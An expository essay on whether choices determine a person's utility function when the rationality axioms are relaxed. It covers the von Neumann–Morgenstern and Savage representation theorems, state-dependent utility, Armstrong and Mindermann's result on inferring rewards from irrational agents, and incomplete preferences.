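# Whether utility can be determined from choices when rationality axioms are relaxed

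## How choices can fix a utility function

Decision theory studies how people choose, and how they ought to choose, when they are unsure of the outcome. Its standard form, expected utility theory, describes a person's wants with a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number meant to represent how strongly the person wants it. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. According to the theory, a person should choose the option with the highest expected utility.

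Few people could report such numbers. Frank Ramsey in 1926, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, and Leonard Savage in 1954 worked out how to infer them from preferences instead. Each laid down conditions on preferences, the axioms of rationality, and argued that anyone who obeys them chooses as though maximising expected utility. Such a result is called a representation theorem. The utility function it gives is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. Real people break the axioms, however, and whether their choices still determine their utilities depends a good deal on how the theorems derive numbers from choices.

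A preference is an attitude of liking one option at least as much as another, while a choice is an act. Economists who hold to revealed preference theory treat a preference as nothing more than a pattern of choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice. On this view, choices are usually good evidence of preferences, but not infallible. For example, someone who boards the wrong bus did not prefer its destination. The theorems are about preferences, so applying them to choices requires assuming that people choose what they prefer.

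### Ranking outcomes and measuring strength

A ≽ B means that a person likes A at least as well as B, A ≻ B that she strictly prefers A, and A ~ B that she is indifferent between them. If there are finitely many options, she can compare any two of them, and her preferences are transitive (if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C), then the options can be given numbers in the same order as her preferences. Such a utility is ordinal, which means it represents only the ranking, so any other numbers in the same order would do just as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* compares this with Mohs' scale of mineral hardness, where talc has 1 and topaz 8. Topaz has the higher number because it scratches talc, but the difference of 7 doesn't measure how much harder it is.

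Ordinal utility is not enough for decisions under uncertainty, and the same entry shows why with an umbrella. The probability of rain is 0.6, and here are two utility functions for the possible outcomes of a walk:

| Outcome | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Dry, no umbrella to carry | 10 | 8 |
| Dry, carrying the umbrella | 5 | 4 |
| Wet | 0 | 2 |

On the first function, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. On the second, the figures are 4 and 4.4, so leaving it is now better, even though both functions rank the outcomes in the same order. The advice changes because carrying the umbrella is halfway from the worst outcome to the best on the first function, but only a third of the way on the second. A utility function that measures these relative distances, and so strength of preference, is called cardinal, and it cannot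 be determined from rankings of sure outcomes alone.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's solution, which Ramsey had anticipated, was to look at preferences between lotteries, options that yield prizes with known probabilities. Let {pA, (1−p)B} stand for the lottery that yields A with probability p and B otherwise, where A and B may be outcomes or further lotteries. The four axioms are:

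- *Completeness.* For any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A. The person can compare any two lotteries.
- *Transitivity.* If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- *Continuity.* If A ≽ B ≽ C, then there is some probability p at which B ~ {pA, (1−p)C}. A middling option always has an equal among the gambles on a better and a worse one.
- *Independence.* For any C and any p above 0, A ≽ B if and only if {pA, (1−p)C} ≽ {pB, (1−p)C}. Mixing the same third thing into two options, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them as it was.

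Some authors state only the "if A ≽ B" half of independence. The other half matters because it excludes a person who values any chance of the best outcome, short of certainty, no more than the worst outcome. Two background assumptions that are easy to overlook are that the person has preferences over every lottery built by mixing others, and that she treats a lottery whose prizes are lotteries as equal to the simple one with the same final probabilities.

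The theorem is that preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u such that the person likes one lottery at least as well as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. Bonanno (2015), a game theory textbook, gives a short proof that shows how each axiom is used. Completeness and transitivity rank the outcomes from best to worst. Continuity ensures that, for each intermediate outcome, there is a gamble on the best and the worst that the person likes equally well. The chance of winning the best outcome in that gamble becomes the intermediate outcome's utility.

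By independence, the person is then indifferent each time a middling prize in a lottery is replaced with its equivalent gamble. By transitivity, they are also indifferent between the original lottery and the final one, in which only the best and worst outcomes remain. The chance of the best outcome in the final lottery is the original lottery's expected utility, which is the sum of the original probabilities, each multiplied by the utility of its prize.

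Finally, the person must prefer a larger chance of the best outcome to a smaller one. Bonanno makes this a separate axiom, monotonicity. It follows from the two-way form of independence above, because the two gambles differ only in a portion of probability that one assigns to the best outcome and the other to the worst.

### One measurement, worked through

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a traveller prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We can set u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1, then ask her to choose between Bangkok for certain and a gamble that yields Cardiff with probability p and Amsterdam otherwise. If she takes Bangkok at p = 0.1 and the gamble at p = 0.95, she is indifferent at some probability in between. Suppose this is p = 0.75. The gamble's expected utility is then 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.75, so u(Bangkok) =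 0.75. If she had instead been indifferent at p = 0.05, u(Bangkok) would be 0.05, and she would consider Bangkok hardly better than Amsterdam.

The traveller's utility of 0.75 for Bangkok can also be used to predict her other choices. For example, a raffle with a 20% chance of Cardiff, 40% of Bangkok and 40% of Amsterdam has an expected utility of 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.5. If she obeys the axioms, she will be indifferent between this raffle and a coin toss for Cardiff or Amsterdam. Bonanno points out that finding the utilities of m outcomes takes at most m − 1 questions. The first asks for the ranking and each of the others for one changeover point, and none of them has to mention utility.

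### Why only the zero and the unit stay free

Setting Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1 was a convention. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would have to be 4, still three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff, and the new function would be u′ = 4u + 1. Since the probabilities in a lottery add up to 1, any change of the form u′ = au + b, with a above 0, multiplies every expected utility by a and adds b, so the order of the lotteries stays the same.

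Once the worst and best outcomes have been assigned utilities, a person's preferences fix the utility of every outcome in between. Suppose two functions both assign 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best, but one assigns 0.6 to some middle outcome and the other assigns it 0.5. Both give an expected utility of 0.6 to a gamble with a 0.6 chance of the best outcome and a 0.4 chance of the worst. The first function therefore implies that the person is indifferent between the gamble and the middle outcome, while the second implies that she strictly prefers the gamble. She cannot do both, so the two functions cannot both fit her preferences.

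Temperature scales work the same way. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and units, but if one rise in temperature is twice another in Celsius, it is also twice the other in Fahrenheit. Likewise, the preferences determine that the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff, but not whether Cardiff is good in any absolute sense or how one person's utility compares with another's. Two travellers could have identical preferences over all these gambles, yet one might be delighted with Cardiff while the other merely considers it the least bad option.

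### Probabilities from preferences as well

Known probabilities are rare outside casinos. A mountaineer deciding whether to attempt a summit has at most some weather statistics and her own judgement of them. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage therefore replaced lotteries with acts, which yield different outcomes in different states of the world. Leaving the umbrella at home, for example, yields a wet stroll if it rains and a comfortable one if it does not. Bets then reveal beliefs. Someone who would rather stake a prize on heads than the same prize on tails presumably thinks heads likelier, provided that the prize is worth the same to her however the coin lands and that a different prize would not reverse her preference. Savage turned both provisos into axioms. He added a relative of independence, the sure-thing principle, which says that if two acts yield the same outcomes in some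 states, the preference between them should not depend on what those outcomes are. He also assumed that the states can be divided into events as improbable as one likes. From six axioms in all, he derived a unique probability function to represent the person's degrees of belief. He then used von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to obtain a utility function, unique up to the choice of zero and unit.

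Bradley (2014), in *Decision Theory*, credits Savage with the first rigorous derivation of utility and probability together from conditions on preference. Abdellaoui and Wakker (2020), in *Savage for dummies and experts*, report that decision theorists regard this result as the crowning glory of their field. Part of its attraction, according to Sarin and Wakker (1996) in *A Single-Stage Approach to Anscombe and Aumann's Expected Utility*, is that neither tastes nor beliefs have to come from introspection. They also explain that Anscombe and Aumann later found a considerably simpler derivation that assumes a physical randomising device, such as a roulette wheel.

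### Three questions in one word

The claim that choices "determine" utility can mean that some utility function fits the choices, that only one does, or that the one that fits describes what the person wants. One of these can be true while another is false.

A person's choices may not maximise expected utility under any utility function. Bonanno imagines that Susan prefers a 25% chance of outcome o₂ (otherwise o₃) to a 20% chance of outcome o₁ (otherwise o₃). Call the utilities of o₁, o₂ and o₃ a, b and c. If Susan maximises expected utility, then 0.25b + 0.75c > 0.2a + 0.8c, which simplifies to b > 0.8a + 0.2c. So she must also prefer o₂ for certain to an 80% chance of o₁ and a 20% chance of o₃. If she does not, no values of a, b and c fit both of her preferences. Experimenters often find people whose preferences clash in this general way.

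More than one utility function may fit the same choices. Ordinal utility is the extreme case, but the problem can also arise in expected utility theory. Richard Jeffrey developed a version in which people have preferences between propositions and need not consider Savage's more artificial acts. Ethan Bolker proved a representation theorem for it, but even someone who meets all its conditions may fit several pairs of probability and utility functions that differ in more than the choice of zero and unit. Uniqueness also depends on holding the decision rule fixed. If the traveller maximises expected utility, her choices fit values of 0 for Amsterdam, 0.75 for Bangkok and 1 for Cardiff. The same choices fit values of 0, 9/16 and 1 if she ranks gambles by the expected *square root* of these values. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem rules out the second set only on the assumption that she maximises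 expected utility.

Even a unique utility function may not measure how strongly someone wants an outcome. Two travellers might both switch from a certain trip to Bangkok to a gamble on Cardiff when the chance of Cardiff reaches 75%. One likes Bangkok nearly as much as Cardiff, while the other finds Bangkok middling but dislikes suspense so much that she gambles only when the odds are strongly in her favour. Both are assigned a utility of 0.75 for Bangkok. As a measure of desire, that seems right for the first traveller and wrong for the second, and the theorem provides no way to distinguish them. This would not trouble Bonanno, who treats a utility function as a tool for representing a ranking of lotteries, "nothing more than that". *Savage Revisited* (Shafer, 1986) describes a still more modest, constructive reading of the theory, in which an expected utility analysis is an argument by analogy.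 It likens a person's problem to that of a gambler in a pure game of chance, and the likeness may or may not be convincing.

Beliefs raise the same difficulty. Savage defined thinking one event more likely than another as preferring to bet on the first. A person indifferent between all outcomes would have no such preferences, but she could surely still think rain more likely than snow.

### Demands of reason and demands of the proof

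The axioms have different justifications. Transitivity is arguably a requirement of rationality, and the usual defence is the money pump. Suppose someone likes B at least as well as A and C at least as well as B, but strictly prefers A to C. Starting with A, she is willing to swap it for B, then swap B for C, and then pay a little to swap C for A. She ends up with A again but less money, even though each swap was consistent with her preferences.

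Savage's assumption that events can be divided into ever less probable ones is a structural axiom, meaning that the proof depends on it but a person who violated it would not be making a mistake. His requirement that people have preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states is also structural. It covers impossible acts, such as one that results in a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's assumption that the options include endless mixtures of lotteries is structural too. Jeffrey admitted that one of the axioms in his own theory "is there because we need it."

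It is less clear whether rationality requires completeness and continuity. Many philosophers think that a person's judgements must be consistent, but deny that the person must have a judgement on every pair of options, as completeness requires. Many people say they would not accept any risk of death, however small, for $10, which would violate continuity. Yet the same people will cross a road to pick up a $10 note, which carries a small risk of death.

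A theorem can therefore fail to apply to a reasonable person simply because she has too few preferences. Suppose the traveller has compared Bangkok with only two gambles between Cardiff and Amsterdam. She prefers Bangkok to a 50% chance of Cardiff, but she prefers a 90% chance of Cardiff to Bangkok. These preferences violate no requirement of rationality, but they establish only that her utility for Bangkok is between 0.5 and 0.9, on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

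## Why dropping rationality seems to leave utility undetermined

Suppose a travel agent offers the traveller two cities at a time, with no gambles. She takes Bangkok over Amsterdam, Cardiff over Bangkok, and Cardiff over Amsterdam. At least three explanations fit these choices. The most obvious is that she maximises a utility function u, with u(Amsterdam) = 0, u(Bangkok) = 0.75 and u(Cardiff) = 1. But she could instead have utilities of 0, −0.75 and −1 and always take what she wants least. Or she may care nothing about holidays and always pick the city that comes last in the alphabet.

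Offering her gambles as well does not show which of these explanations is right. The raffle for the three cities has an expected u of 0.5 and an expected −u of −0.5. The gamble with the highest expected u always has the lowest expected −u, so maximising expected u and minimising expected −u lead to the same choice. A habit of choosing alphabetically does not cover gambles, but a longer habit could, such as following a list that gives a response to every offer she might receive. Such a list can reproduce any choices, and it contains no utilities.

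Most people would dismiss the perverse traveller and the traveller with the list, because they assume that people by and large go for what they want. Without some such assumption, there is a short argument that choices leave utility undetermined:

1. A person's choices result from her utilities, her beliefs and her decision rule, which is the way her utilities and beliefs combine to produce choices.
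2. The representation theorems fix her utilities only on the assumption that her rule is to maximise expected utility.
3. Without that assumption, other combinations of rule and utilities fit the same choices equally well.
4. Therefore, choices alone do not determine her utilities.

The conclusion follows if "equally well" means that no further choices could favour one combination over another. The premises need more scrutiny.

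### Whether there are utilities behind the choices

The argument assumes that utilities are real and help to cause choices, which not everyone accepts. In the draft paper *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, Elliott contrasts two views of credences, a person's degrees of belief. Realists think credences are psychological states that help to cause preferences, while constructivists think they are merely numbers that describe patterns in those preferences.

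The same division exists for utilities, and Bonanno's view that a utility function is only a tool for representing a ranking is constructivist. A constructivist can agree that maximising u and minimising −u fit the same choices but deny that this leaves anything undetermined, since both describe one pattern. The argument is therefore a problem only for people who believe there is a further fact about what the traveller wants, including anyone who thinks she could pick the wrong holiday by her own standards.

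Even a realist need not think that everything that makes choices has utilities. Armstrong, in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, imagines an agent, H, that presses one button until an outside observer presses a button marked X. H then presses a second button instead, and each further press of X makes it switch again. That is H's whole program, apart from shutting off at the end, but knowing it is not enough to decide between several interpretations of H's choices. Perhaps H wants to press the first button, and X works like coercive brain surgery. Perhaps it wants to press the second, and X frees it from annoying social obligations. Or perhaps X changes which button gives it pleasure.

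A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested that H has no values at all, any more than a retractable pen does. The commenter argued that a reward function describes how an agent works only if the agent predicts the consequences of its actions and picks the action that scores highest. Someone replied that many human values are like H's, swayed by random considerations that may or may not be relevant. That is probably true of some human choices. But people sometimes compare consequences, which H never does, so H's lack of determinate wants is weak evidence that people lack them too.

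The argument includes beliefs because different beliefs can lead agents with opposite utilities to the same choice, even when the decision rule is known. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob has four tens, and he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that Bob is unlikely to have four tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have inferred from his confidence that he has the four tens. Her call is rational under either explanation, although the two attribute opposite preferences to her.

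More observation would help in Alice's case, since we could watch what she does when she knows Bob's cards. But it would not help with the perverse traveller, because her choices match the ordinary traveller's in every possible situation.

### Rescaled beliefs and an altered rule

The second premise is hard to dispute, since the traveller's choices also fit a different set of utilities if she ranks options by the expected square root of utility. Zynda made a similar point about beliefs in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000). He argued that unless we simply assume expected utility theory, preferences that fit a set of probabilities also fit credences that break the laws of probability.

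Elliott's construction rescales the credences and changes the decision rule to compensate. In the umbrella example, the probability of rain is 0.6, and the utilities are 10 for a dry walk without the umbrella, 5 for carrying it and 0 for getting wet. The construction multiplies each probability by 9 and adds 1, so the credence in rain becomes 6.4, the credence in dry weather 4.6, and the credence in "rain or dry", which is certain, 10. These are not probabilities, because they exceed 1 and because the credences in rain and in dry weather add up to 11 rather than 10.

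The ordinary rule no longer works with these numbers. Taking the umbrella would be worth 10 × 5 = 50 if we count "rain or dry" as one event, but 6.4 × 5 + 4.6 × 5 = 55 if we count rain and dry weather separately. The altered rule therefore subtracts the utility once for every event:

- Leaving the umbrella is worth (6.4 × 0 − 0) + (4.6 × 10 − 10) = 36.
- Taking it is worth (6.4 × 5 − 5) + (4.6 × 5 − 5) = 45.

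The expected utilities were 4 and 5, so both have been multiplied by 9. The factor is always 9, because (9p + 1)u − u = 9pu. So anyone who maximises expected utility with ordinary probabilities also maximises the altered quantity with the strange credences.

Elliott argues that this is the same account of what goes on in someone's head in different notation, rather than a rival one, and compares it with length. If we lay a 2-metre rod end to end with a 3-metre rod, the total is 5 metres. If we instead recorded each length as 10 raised to the number of metres, the rods would measure 100 and 1,000, and the two together 100,000. We would then combine lengths by multiplying instead of adding, but the rods themselves would be no different.

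According to Elliott, two decision theories describe the same psychology if their credences and their utilities can each be translated one-to-one, any credences can still be combined with any utilities, and the translated theory always yields the same preferences. Zynda's construction meets these conditions. But Elliott counts it as a real difference if someone's credence in dry weather is 0.16 instead of 0.4 and a separate attitude to risk leads her to weight it as though it were 0.4.

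This test weakens some of the easiest examples of indeterminacy. The square-root rule, for instance, only changes the notation, unless some fact about how strongly the traveller wants Bangkok, apart from its role in her choices, makes one utility for it right and the other wrong.

The same goes for minimising −u. Golfers try to get the lowest score, but that doesn't mean they want to do badly. The perverse traveller is a real alternative only if the minus sign stands for something about her, for example that she would be happier in Amsterdam. So the argument needs pairs of rule and utilities that fit the same choices but differ in what they imply about the person.

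### Two accounts of someone who obeys every axiom

State-dependent utility is a clearer case. A utility function is state-dependent if the same prize can be worth more in some states of the world than in others. If utility can vary in this way, the choices of a person who obeys all of Savage's axioms can still fit two very different accounts of what she believes and wants.

Suppose someone bets on tomorrow's weather for a small or large prize. On one account, she thinks the probability of rain is 0.6, and the utilities of no prize, the small prize and the large prize are 0, 5 and 10 whatever the weather. On the other, she thinks the probability of rain is only 0.2, but the utility of each prize is three times as high as in the first account if it rains and half as high if it stays dry.

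| Bet | Rain 0.6, prizes worth the same in any weather | Rain 0.2, prizes worth more in rain |
|---|---|---|
| Large prize if it rains, otherwise nothing | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.2 × 30 = 6 |
| Small prize in any weather | 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5 | 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 5 |
| Large prize if it stays dry, otherwise nothing | 0.4 × 10 = 4 | 0.8 × 5 = 4 |

The two accounts also agree about every other bet, because tripling the utilities in rain makes up for dividing the probability of rain by three, and halving the utilities in dry weather makes up for doubling the probability of dry weather. But the accounts differ in more than notation, since she expects rain on only one of them. Elliott also counts state-dependent utility as different in substance.

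Savage tried to exclude cases in which the weather affects the value of a prize, but his axioms exclude only some of them. Someone who prefers an umbrella to an ice cream in rain, but the ice cream in dry weather, violates an axiom. The person betting on the weather prefers the large prize to the small one whether or not it rains, so she violates none of the axioms. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane point out that Savage's result needs the added assumption that each outcome has the same value in every state, and that no condition on preferences between acts can express this assumption.

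Sometimes we could treat any of several kinds of outcome as having constant value. Suppose tomorrow's exchange rate will be either 100 or 200 yen to the dollar, and a trader is indifferent between a ticket that pays $1 at the first rate and one that pays $1 at the second. If a dollar is worth the same to her at both rates, she must think the rates equally likely. But the tickets can also be described as paying 100 yen and 200 yen. If yen have constant value instead, and 200 yen are worth twice as much to her as 100, she must think the rate of 100 twice as likely, with a probability of 2/3. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane explain in *State-Dependent Utilities* that, in general, the "unique" probability such theorems derive from preferences depends on which outcomes we treat as constant in value.

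One response is to choose among the probabilities on grounds other than the preferences. In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler allow utility to depend on events, accept that the probabilities are then not unique, and offer an economic reason for selecting one of them.

In the weather example, her choices still determine how the prizes compare within each kind of weather. On both accounts, the small prize is halfway between nothing and the large prize, in rain (15 out of 30) and in dry weather (2.5 out of 5). But her choices do not determine how much a prize in rain is worth compared with the same prize in dry weather, or how likely she thinks rain is. This problem does not arise in von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries if the person accepts the stated probabilities, because changing the utilities would require changing probabilities that are already fixed.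 Still, the example shows that assuming the axioms and the rule is not always enough to determine utility fully, even for a perfectly rational person.

### Any reward function fits any behaviour

A much more general result comes from machine learning, where researchers try to infer what people want from what they do so that a machine can help them. This is called inverse reinforcement learning. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what happens to it if we assume nothing about how rational the person is. Their setting has three parts:

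- A *policy*, π, specifies what the person does in every situation.
- A *reward function*, R, gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. It plays the part of a utility function, and the person's long-run aim is to collect as much reward as possible.
- A *planner*, p, takes a reward function and produces a policy. It includes everything about how the person gets from wants to actions, so all her biases and mistakes belong to it.

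A planner p and a reward function R are compatible with a policy π if the planner produces that policy when given that reward function, that is, if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann generously assume that the observer already knows how the environment works and the person's whole policy, including what she would do in situations that never arise, so collecting more data cannot help.

Their theorem states that, for any policy and any reward function, some planner makes the two compatible. The proof uses a planner that produces the person's actual policy whatever reward function it is given. If the traveller always chooses Cardiff, we can say that she wants to go to Amsterdam, or even to die, and that her planner makes her choose Cardiff anyway.

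One could object that a reward function that never makes a difference to what someone does is not a description of what she wants. This seems right to me of the planner in the proof, but it

 does not rescue the inference from choices to wants. For any planner p, there is a reversed planner, −p, which treats each reward function as p would treat its negative. If p and R are compatible with someone's policy, then so are −p and −R. The reversed planner does respond to rewards, and if the person's wants changed, her actions would change too. This is the perverse traveller again, as a claim about what she wants and not a way of writing it down.

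Getting the reward function wrong can lead to a policy with high *regret*. For a given reward function, a policy's regret is the highest expected reward that any policy could collect minus the expected reward that this policy collects. Suppose a machine has to send the traveller to Amsterdam or Cardiff, with no information about which she wants. If it picks Cardiff, her reward might be −1 for Cardiff and 1 for Amsterdam, which gives a regret of 2, the worst possible. Tossing a coin would reduce the expected regret to 1. Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that no policy can guarantee a regret below half of the worst possible, and Armstrong and Mindermann apply their result to planners.

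The novelty of this part is debatable. In the NIPS reviews of the paper (2018), one referee argued that Everitt and colleagues had in effect already proved it, and advised emphasizing the simplicity results more.

### Why simplicity does not pick out the right pair

Scientists often face several theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. It is natural to hope that this would also rule out perverse planners. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it doesn't. They measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both, which is called their Kolmogorov complexity. They then describe three "degenerate" pairs that fit any policy:

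- The planner always produces the policy, and the reward is 0 for everything. The person wants nothing and acts from habit.
- The planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for doing what the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else. All the person wants is to act exactly as she does.
- The planner takes whichever action has the *lowest* immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for doing what the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else. The person does the thing she wants least at every step.

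The proof that the degenerate pairs are simple starts with the shortest program that outputs a compatible pair. A short extra instruction applies that pair's planner to its reward function, which gives the policy. Another short instruction turns the policy into a degenerate pair, for example by building a planner that always produces that policy and pairing it with a reward of 0. So each degenerate pair needs a program at most slightly longer than the shortest one. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also takes only a short instruction, so the right pair and its reversed version are about equally simple.

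The proof assumes that these instructions are short in the programming language we use. They are in ordinary languages, where finding the highest of several numbers takes little more than a loop. But someone could invent a language in which the code for the right pair is a single 0 and every other pair needs an enormous program. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable by requiring the extra length to be at most some constant c, which must be low enough by our intuitive standards.

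They conjecture, but do not prove, that the right pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. One of their informal reasons is that the right pair would have to contain a great deal of information about human biases. In anchoring experiments, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of these people's planning would have to specify how large this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Another reason is that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, so any particular account of someone's mistakes seems to involve choices that her behaviour does not determine.

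These reasons are not conclusive. A description can contain more information than the thing it describes and still be the shortest way to produce it. The shortest program for the first million digits of pi probably calculates them, even though it then includes a method that the digits alone do not include. Similarly, the shortest program for a person's behaviour might first work out what she wants and then how she tries to get it, mistakes included.

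If so, the size of c matters a lot. The usual way of turning simplicity into probability halves a theory's prior probability for each extra bit of program length. A degenerate pair whose program is 10 bits longer than the right pair's is therefore about a thousand times less probable. So unless c is very small or the conjecture is true, the proof doesn't show that simplicity is useless against the degenerate pairs. One of the NIPS referees made a related complaint, that the constant in the submitted version could be large and the paper should put an upper limit on it, but still expected the central claim to hold.

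The reversed twin is harder to exclude, since it may differ from the right pair by little more than two minus signs. Other measures of simplicity have not solved the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann show that counting a program's running time as well as its length makes little difference. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but not mixtures of them, such as one in which a person acts from habit in half of all situations and, in the other half, wants only to act as she does.

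One possible objection is that the same argument would make the laws of nature unknowable, a conclusion physicists do not draw. Physics also has degenerate theories, such as an empty initial state with a single law that lists everything that will ever happen. Armstrong, in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, compares general relativity with the theory that invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. He argues that it makes no practical difference which theory we use, because their predictions are identical. But if two theories of the traveller's wants make identical predictions, one may still imply that we should send her to Cardiff and the other that we should send her to Amsterdam. This explains why the ambiguity matters more for wants than for particles, but it does not show that simplicity is a worse guide to wants than to the laws of physics.

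### Weakening the assumptions instead of dropping them

The best reply to the whole argument is that it works only if we give up *every* assumption about how wants lead to choices. People's violations of the axioms don't justify going that far, since someone who is inconsistent about gambles may still choose Cardiff because she likes it.

Suppose we assume only that, when no gambles are involved, the traveller takes whichever city she wants more. That excludes the perverse traveller and the one who follows the alphabet, and it gives us the order of her utilities, though not the distances between them. If she also maximises expected utility, her indifference between Bangkok and a 75% chance of Cardiff fixes her utility for Bangkok at 0.75. If she may instead treat a probability as up to 0.1 higher or lower than it is, her utility for Bangkok must be between 0.65 and 0.85. If the distortion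 can be as large as 0.25, her utility could be anything from 0.5 up to nearly 1. Weaker assumptions give a wider range, but her choices can still limit that range when she is not perfectly rational.

Armstrong and Mindermann think it is too strong to assume that people are rational apart from random noise, and too weak to assume only that the right explanation is simple. They hope that an assumption in between will be enough, and their theorems do not rule this out. People's irrationality therefore does not by itself show that nothing determines their utilities. One would also have to show that no assumption weaker than rationality is both true of people and strong enough to be useful.

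However, the reply does not show that choices *alone* determine utility. We cannot infer from the traveller's indifference at 75% that she distorts probabilities by at most 0.1, because someone who treated 75% as 45%, and whose utility for Bangkok was 0.45, would be indifferent at the same point. A larger set of choices might reveal how she treats probabilities, if we assume that she treats them the same way whatever the prizes are. But this is another assumption about how her wants lead to her choices, and no set of choices could confirm that she chooses what she wants rather than the opposite.

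Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative* because they concern what counts as approximately rational behaviour and which wants are likely before any behaviour is observed. They point out that people constantly judge what others want and when others are making a mistake, and that these judgements often agree. The theorems apply to human observers too, so people must share some assumptions that they did not learn from watching behaviour.

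Agreement does not make the assumptions true, however, and people tend to disagree in the difficult cases. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people violate independence. The respondents disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing arguments for the other side. An observer who relied on their judgements would have to decide whose to use, and whether to use the ones they gave before or after hearing the arguments.

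## When preferences are incomplete or go in circles

If someone breaks only one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, how much her choices reveal about her utilities depends on which one. If she cannot compare some options, her choices limit her utilities to a range. If her preferences go in a circle, no utility function fits them.

### A range instead of a number

Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves had doubts about the completeness axiom. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021) quotes their remark that it is "very dubious" whether treating the axiom as valid is appropriate or even convenient.

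Suppose the traveller prefers Bangkok to a gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam if the chance of Cardiff is 40% or lower, and prefers the gamble if the chance is 60% or higher. In between, she neither prefers one to the other nor considers them equally good. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff has a utility of 1, no single utility for Bangkok fits her preferences. A utility of 0.5, for example, would mean that she prefers Bangkok to a gamble with a 45% chance of Cardiff, which she does not.

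A set of utility functions does describe her preferences, with one function for each value of u(Bangkok) from 0.4 to 0.6. She likes one option at least as well as another if and only if its expected utility is at least as high on *every* function in the set. A 45% chance of Cardiff has a higher expected utility than Bangkok when u(Bangkok) = 0.4 and a lower one when u(Bangkok) = 0.6, so she has no preference between them.

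The set still predicts many of her choices. A raffle with a 20% chance of Cardiff, 40% of Bangkok and 40% of Amsterdam has an expected utility of 0.2 + 0.4b, where b is the utility of Bangkok. This is between 0.36 and 0.44, so she prefers a coin toss between Cardiff and Amsterdam, which has an expected utility of 0.5 on every function in the set.

She also prefers Bangkok to the raffle, because b is greater than 0.2 + 0.4b whenever b is above 1/3. This preference can't be inferred from the intervals alone, because the raffle's interval, 0.36 to 0.44, overlaps with Bangkok's, 0.4 to 0.6. Manzini and Mariotti (2008), in *On the Representation of Incomplete Preferences over Risky Alternatives*, give conditions under which intervals are enough to represent a person's preferences. In general, though, a set of functions contains more information than intervals do, because it records how the utilities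 vary together.

### In what sense the set is unique

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved that such a set exists for anyone who satisfies the other axioms, with a slightly stronger form of continuity. An earlier draft, which appeared under a pseudonym as Manolo (2002), *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, states the continuity condition. Suppose a person likes each lottery in one sequence at least as well as the matching lottery in another. If both sequences approach limits, she must like the first limit at least as well as the second. The theorem also requires the outcomes to form a compact space, as any finite list does.

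The stronger continuity condition can matter only when there are infinitely many outcomes. McCarthy and colleagues show that if the space of lotteries has at most countably many dimensions, independence and a common weaker condition guarantee that some set of expected utility functions represents the preferences. In any larger space, some preferences satisfy both conditions but have no such representation.

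The set is unique in a looser sense than a single utility function is. We can multiply any function in the set by a positive number, shift it by a constant, or add to the set a weighted average of functions already in it, and it will still represent the same preferences. For example, the two functions with u(Bangkok) = 0.4 and u(Bangkok) = 0.6 represent the traveller as well as the whole range does, because every function in between is an average of these two. But we could not add a function with u(Bangkok) = 0.7, because Bangkok would then be better than a 60% chance of Cardiff, and she prefers the gamble. Her preferences therefore determine the ends of the range, 0.4 and 0.6, as exactly as complete preferences determine a single number.

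Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, had earlier kept a single utility function but required less of it. If the person prefers one lottery to another, the first must have the higher expected utility, and if she is indifferent, their expected utilities must be equal. The converse need not hold. Any value of u(Bangkok) strictly between 0.4 and 0.6 meets these requirements for the traveller. If she chooses by such a function, she never takes an option when she prefers another available one. But we cannot recover her preferences from the function, because it also ranks options between which she is undecided.

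Aumann (1964) reported that one of his original theorems was false as stated, and repaired it with a stronger continuity assumption.

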